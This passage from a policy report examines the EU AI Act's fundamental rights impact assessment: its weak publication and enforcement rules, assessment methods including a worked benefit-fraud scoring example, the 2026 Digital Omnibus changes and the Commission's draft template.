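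Article 27 does not require anyone to publish the assessment. Separate registration rules require public authorities to enter their use of high-risk systems in the EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings. The university's applicants could therefore read a summary, but the bank's customers would have no right to see anything. Police, migration and border authorities still have to do a FRIA, but they register in a non-public section of the database and do not have to supply the summary. If the Hungarian police assessed a facial recognition system before a march, the marchers could not read even the summary.

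Enforcement is weak as well. Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for breaches of certain provisions, including deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA in Article 27. Member States must set their own penalties for other breaches of the Act, so a university that skips its FRIA might face a fine in one country and a warning in another.

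Deployers may face the EU-level fines indirectly. Article 26 requires them to suspend a system and inform the authorities if they have reason to consider that it presents a risk to fundamental rights. A university whose own FRIA describes a serious risk could hardly claim that it had no reason to think so. This duty is probably the closest the Act comes to the ban that Parliament wanted, but it also gives deployers a reason to write bland assessments.

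These cuts weaken AWO's answer to the complaint about duplication. Lawrence-Archer had listed publication, consultation and the ban on use among the advantages of a FRIA over a DPIA, while noting that much depended on the final drafting. Article 27 kept only part of the publication requirement and dropped consultation and the ban on use. The main remaining advantages are the explicit focus on fundamental rights and the coverage of systems that use no personal data.

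The negotiated text fell short of the July 2023 statement, which ECNL and Amnesty had helped draft, on private deployers, publication and participation. The European Disability Forum, which had also helped draft the July statement, published its own on 3 April 2024, titled "EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights". Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, cites the 2024 statement for the criticism that Article 27 does not require meaningful engagement with the people concerned.

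### A minimum that public bodies can exceed

Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, nevertheless argues that Article 27 has more force than its wording suggests, because the Act treats providers and deployers differently. If a provider's system meets the Act's requirements, a Member State generally cannot demand more before allowing it onto the market, since that would obstruct free trade within the EU. But nothing in the Act obliges a public body to use AI. Gill-Pedro reasons that if a public body can refuse a system altogether, it can also examine the system more thoroughly than Article 27 requires.

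Gill-Pedro's legal argument for this is an analogy with the 1993 *Keck* judgment. In that case the EU's Court of Justice distinguished rules about a product, such as its ingredients or packaging, from rules about how shops may sell it, such as opening hours. Rules about selling generally fall outside EU free movement law if they affect domestic and imported goods equally. Gill-Pedro thinks a public body's decision about whether to use AI is similar, so a provider could not challenge it by invoking free movement or its own right to conduct a business.

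On this reading, a local authority could do a FRIA even for a spam filter, a kind of system that ECNL's 2022 draft covered but Parliament left out. In Gill-Pedro's example, the authority worries that the filter might block emails from people who are suicidal or mentally ill. The authority could also consult more widely than the Act requires, which fits the wording "could involve" in Recital 96.

The difficulty is Recital 1, which states that Member States may not restrict the use of AI unless the Act explicitly allows them to. Gill-Pedro replies that an authority deciding what to use is acting as a customer, not regulating the market. The answer might differ if authorities coordinated their refusals in a way that protected domestic companies. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 27, so the analogy with *Keck* remains untested.

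The argument is convincing for a single council deciding what software to use. It less clearly protects a national law requiring every public body to go beyond Article 27, since that looks more like a restriction on use. It also helps only where an authority wants to do more. A police force that doesn't want to examine how its cameras affect protesters can stop at the six items. ECNL had campaigned for a duty so that protection would not depend on an authority's goodwill.

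Gill-Pedro's main argument does not cover private employers, but a footnote mentions Article 2(11), which allows Member States to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. A government might use it to make the supermarket chain assess software that manages its staff. It is less certain that a government could require the same for recruitment software, because job applicants are not yet the chain's workers.

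## How the assessment is to be carried out

Article 27 lists what a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) must contain but gives no method for carrying one out. Deployers must identify specific risks of harm, for example, but have to work out for themselves how to look for those risks and which to take most seriously. Recent research suggests that many deployers would struggle to do this.

### Where organisations start from

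In 2024 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied how organisations assess the risks of high-risk AI. Van der Have's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a presentation of the study, describes desk research, interviews and focus groups in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

The results came out on 4 December 2025. FRA (2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and reported that many people in the field "do not know how to systematically assess or mitigate" risks to fundamental rights. They knew about privacy and discrimination but tended to overlook other rights, which in a benefits office might include the right to social assistance. Their efforts to reduce risks were patchy, and FRA warned that human oversight was not enough. This seems right, since an official with a hundred flagged files to check each day may accept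 whatever the software suggests.

The study also gives reason to doubt organisations' assessments of themselves. According to eucrim's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of the report, FRA found these often insufficient because of gaps in knowledge and the temptation to do the minimum. But the interviews took place around the time of the Act's adoption, before anyone had to do a FRIA, so they show where organisations were starting from rather than how they will behave under a legal duty.

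Two years later, the method was still unclear. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), one privacy professional said that "there is no accepted methodology" for FRIAs and was waiting for guidance from the AI Office and national authorities. This person had already done a FRIA using the English version of the IAMA, the Dutch human rights assessment that ECNL had cited in 2022. Another worried that assessing fundamental rights could mean "invading some other team's scope". Better guidance may not solve that problem, because the staff who write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) may have no authority over matters such as how inspectors treat claimants.

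### The guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute

In 2022 ECNL wanted the Commission to adopt a standard method. No official method was available by 12 December 2025, when ECNL published its own with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) is mainly for public authorities, though any organisation can use it. AlgorithmWatch and the researcher Michele Loi contributed extensively to its questionnaire template. Gianclaudio Malgieri, who had helped launch the academics' appeal of 2023, was among the outside experts who advised on the guide.

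ECNL warned against reducing the FRIA to a checklist and wanted it to "inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact". ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, an online course for civil-society groups, sets out the guide's five phases. Four happen in sequence: planning, assessing and reducing harm, deciding whether to deploy, and monitoring. The fifth, consultation with affected people, continues throughout.

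Suppose a municipal benefits office wants to buy software that scores housing benefit claims for possible fraud, so that inspectors can check the highest-scoring claims first. The office would need to carry out a FRIA because it is a public authority and Annex III covers AI used in essential public benefits.

**Planning.** The office decides who will do the assessment, when, with what resources and whom to consult. It also decides exactly which system and use to assess. If the office suspends payments while it investigates, most of the harm may come from the suspension, and an assessment of the score alone would miss it. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute recommends in the course that someone at the top be accountable for the FRIA, and that the team include people with human rights expertise and a mandate to advise against using the system. A fraud manager who has already signed the contract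 would be a poor choice to lead the assessment.

**Assessing and reducing harm.** The team writes scenarios of what could go wrong. In one, a recent immigrant rents a room without a standard lease, and two of her documents spell her name differently. The software treats the mismatch as a sign of fraud, the office stops her payments, and she cannot read the letter explaining how to object. She then falls behind on the rent and loses the room.

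The team then rates how severe and how likely each harm is. Under the UN Guiding Principles, to which ECNL links the FRIA, severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. Losing a home is grave and hard to reverse, so the harm to the tenant would be severe even if only a few people suffered it.

To estimate likelihood, the office could test the software on old claims. Suppose it receives 12,000 claims a year, of which 240 are fraudulent. If the software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, inspectors will receive 192 fraudulent claims and 588 honest ones. About three-quarters of the people flagged would be honest, even though the provider could truthfully advertise that its software clears 95% of honest claimants. The office should also check whether the error rate is higher for particular groups, such as tenants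 without a standard lease.

The team then looks for ways to reduce the harm. ECNL regards general promises of staff training as a sign of a weak FRIA, and wants specific measures with someone responsible for each. The office might continue all payments until an inspector confirms fraud, stop using mismatched spellings as a signal, and send letters in the claimant's language. It could name the manager who must make each change before the software is used.

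**Deciding.** The office weighs the remaining risks and decides whether using the software is still proportionate. ECNL believes a strong FRIA includes the option to delay or abandon the system if the office cannot mitigate the risks. It also covers less intrusive alternatives, including "no AI". The office might find that a clearer claim form would prevent many of the honest mistakes its inspectors now spend time on. The office then publishes a summary of its findings.

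**Monitoring.** Once the software is in use, the office checks whether the safeguards work and updates the FRIA when circumstances change. If inspectors keep clearing the same kind of tenant, the office has evidence that the software still flags informal housing as suspicious.

The office should consult affected people or their representatives during every phase. In the course, ECNL gives the example of welfare fraud detection, where migrant organisations can point out language barriers, mismatched documents, informal housing and misleading proxies that the office's own staff may never have encountered. ECNL also expects the office to report back on what it changed in response.

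### Where the guide goes further than the law

Article 27 does not require the office to consult anyone, consider alternatives or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute therefore recommends much of what the negotiators had removed from Parliament's version. It also includes proportionality, which was central to ECNL's 2021 position paper but missing from the criteria in ECNL's 2022 draft.

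As in the 2022 draft, though, the office judges its own safeguards. It can also ignore the guide, since the guide has no legal force.

ECNL wants to help outsiders put pressure on deployers. For example, a tenants' association that finds only a vague summary in the EU database could file a freedom of information request for the full FRIA, along with minutes and procurement documents. ECNL suggests asking the deployer first, because the Act binds supervisory authorities to confidentiality. If the FRIA overlooks an obvious risk, the association can cite this in a complaint to the market surveillance authority or in court. This could work quite well against a benefits office, but less well against a bank, which freedom of information laws usually do not cover, or a police force that can invoke an exception.

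### The Catalan method

The Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT) offers a more structured approach, a free desktop tool for rating four risk indicators for each right that a system affects (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). FRA found that people's knowledge tended not to extend beyond privacy and discrimination, and a user who has to rate each right separately is less likely to stop at those two.

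A related Catalan document, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, combines the two assessments in 64 pages. It begins with the personal data and how the organisation processes it, then covers the AI system and whether each assessment is necessary. The benefits office's data protection officer could start using it immediately. But someone who starts from a list of personal data may not consider the tenant's eviction, and the first pages would make little sense for a system that uses no personal data. ECNL and the Danish Institute start from the planned use and the people it affects, which fits the purpose of Article 27 better but probably requires more work from the office.

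Mantelero, the law professor who traced the FRIA's origins, wrote a separate method for EU-funded researchers in May 2026. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. Rijo reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) that the method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. The ban on averaging is sensible because an average could make the fraud software look fairly safe if it seriously threatened the right to social assistance but hardly affected freedom of expression or religion.

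### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025, while ECNL was finishing its guide, the Commission proposed changing the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it presented as a simplification of rules that largely did not yet apply. Some industry groups wanted to remove the FRIA altogether, according to ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), and for a time there was a risk that the DPIA would in effect replace it. The negotiators kept the FRIA in the deal they reached on 7 May 2026. The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July.

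The main change to the FRIA itself is in Article 27(4). Under the 2024 text, the FRIA complemented any DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by ECNL and eight other organisations, explains that deployers may now cross-reference or quote relevant parts of a DPIA if those parts meet the obligations in Article 27. The AI Office is still responsible for the template under Article 27(5).

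The benefits office could therefore refer to its DPIA for a description of the claimants and the data it holds on them. If the DPIA did not cover the risk of eviction, the office would still have to assess that risk in the FRIA.

ECNL welcomed the outcome on 11 May. It noted that its own guide had also recommended cross-references and that deployers would still have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The joint analysis it signed in June also welcomed the survival of the FRIA, but warned that deployers could claim their DPIA covered everything and then do only part of a FRIA or none at all.

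The two positions are compatible, because a cross-reference can spare deployers from repeating work they have already done, but it can also help them avoid doing the work at all. The warning seems well founded, given how many DPIAs concentrate on data security. A market surveillance authority could catch the worst cases by reading the DPIA behind each reference, but Article 27 does not require it to review the assessments it receives. The nine organisations urged Parliament to reject the whole Omnibus. Rejection would not have endangered the FRIA, since the original Article 27 would have remained in place, with its earlier start date.

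Several other changes could affect FRIAs. If a provider declares that an Annex III system is not high-risk, deployers do not have to do a FRIA for it. The provider must still register the system, but the public entry will no longer include the provider's reasons or the countries where it sells the system. Deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient, which ECNL fears will lower the quality of the assessments. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority, although they keep any powers they have under other laws.

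### When the duty begins

The Omnibus delayed the start of the duty by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, although ECNL and the joint analysis both describe the delay as 15 months.

The lawmakers justified the delay by citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Missing standards are a better reason to delay the duties of providers, who need those standards to check their products. A benefits office can ask how its software might harm tenants without a technical standard. But in August 2026 it would have had no official template and, in some countries, perhaps no authority to notify.

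Many systems will have even longer to comply. Under the Act's transitional rule, systems on the market before 2 December 2027 may avoid the high-risk obligations unless their design changes significantly. For public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If the benefits office started using its software in 2027, it could score claims for almost three years before it had to carry out an assessment meant to precede the first use.

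The Omnibus also clarified that the exemption applies to a whole type and model. Once a provider has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling identical copies without additional obligations. The recital is mainly about providers, but it seems to imply that a bank could buy an old credit scoring model in 2029 and argue that it does not need to do a FRIA. The exemption has no end date for private companies. ECNL and its partners expect providers to rush systems onto the market before the deadline, which seems a reasonable fear.

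### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the official template and asked for comments by 15 January 2027. Its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a questionnaire that the AI Office developed with input from FRA. The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). A draft explanatory notice covers who must do a FRIA, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

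Once the AI Office has finalised the template, deployers will have to use it to prepare the FRIA and to notify the market surveillance authority. The Commission also plans an automated online version. This should help a small council that has only assessed data protection before, though a simple form could also make it easy to give poor answers.

A questionnaire built around the six items in Article 27(1) has no obvious place for consulting affected people. ENNHRI (2025), the network of national human rights institutions, recommended in April 2025 that deployers engage with them throughout the process. It also asked for a consultation on the template, which the Commission is now holding. How the template and its guidance handle DPIAs matters a great deal to ECNL and its partners. For example, a separate question for each right would make it harder for the benefits office to answer with one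 reference to its DPIA.

The AI Office is also looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and has given them until 4 December 2026 to come forward. If too many do, it may select a mix of sizes, sectors and countries. The trial should show whether the questions are clear, but the participants will all be volunteers, as in the pilot that ECNL cited in 2022.
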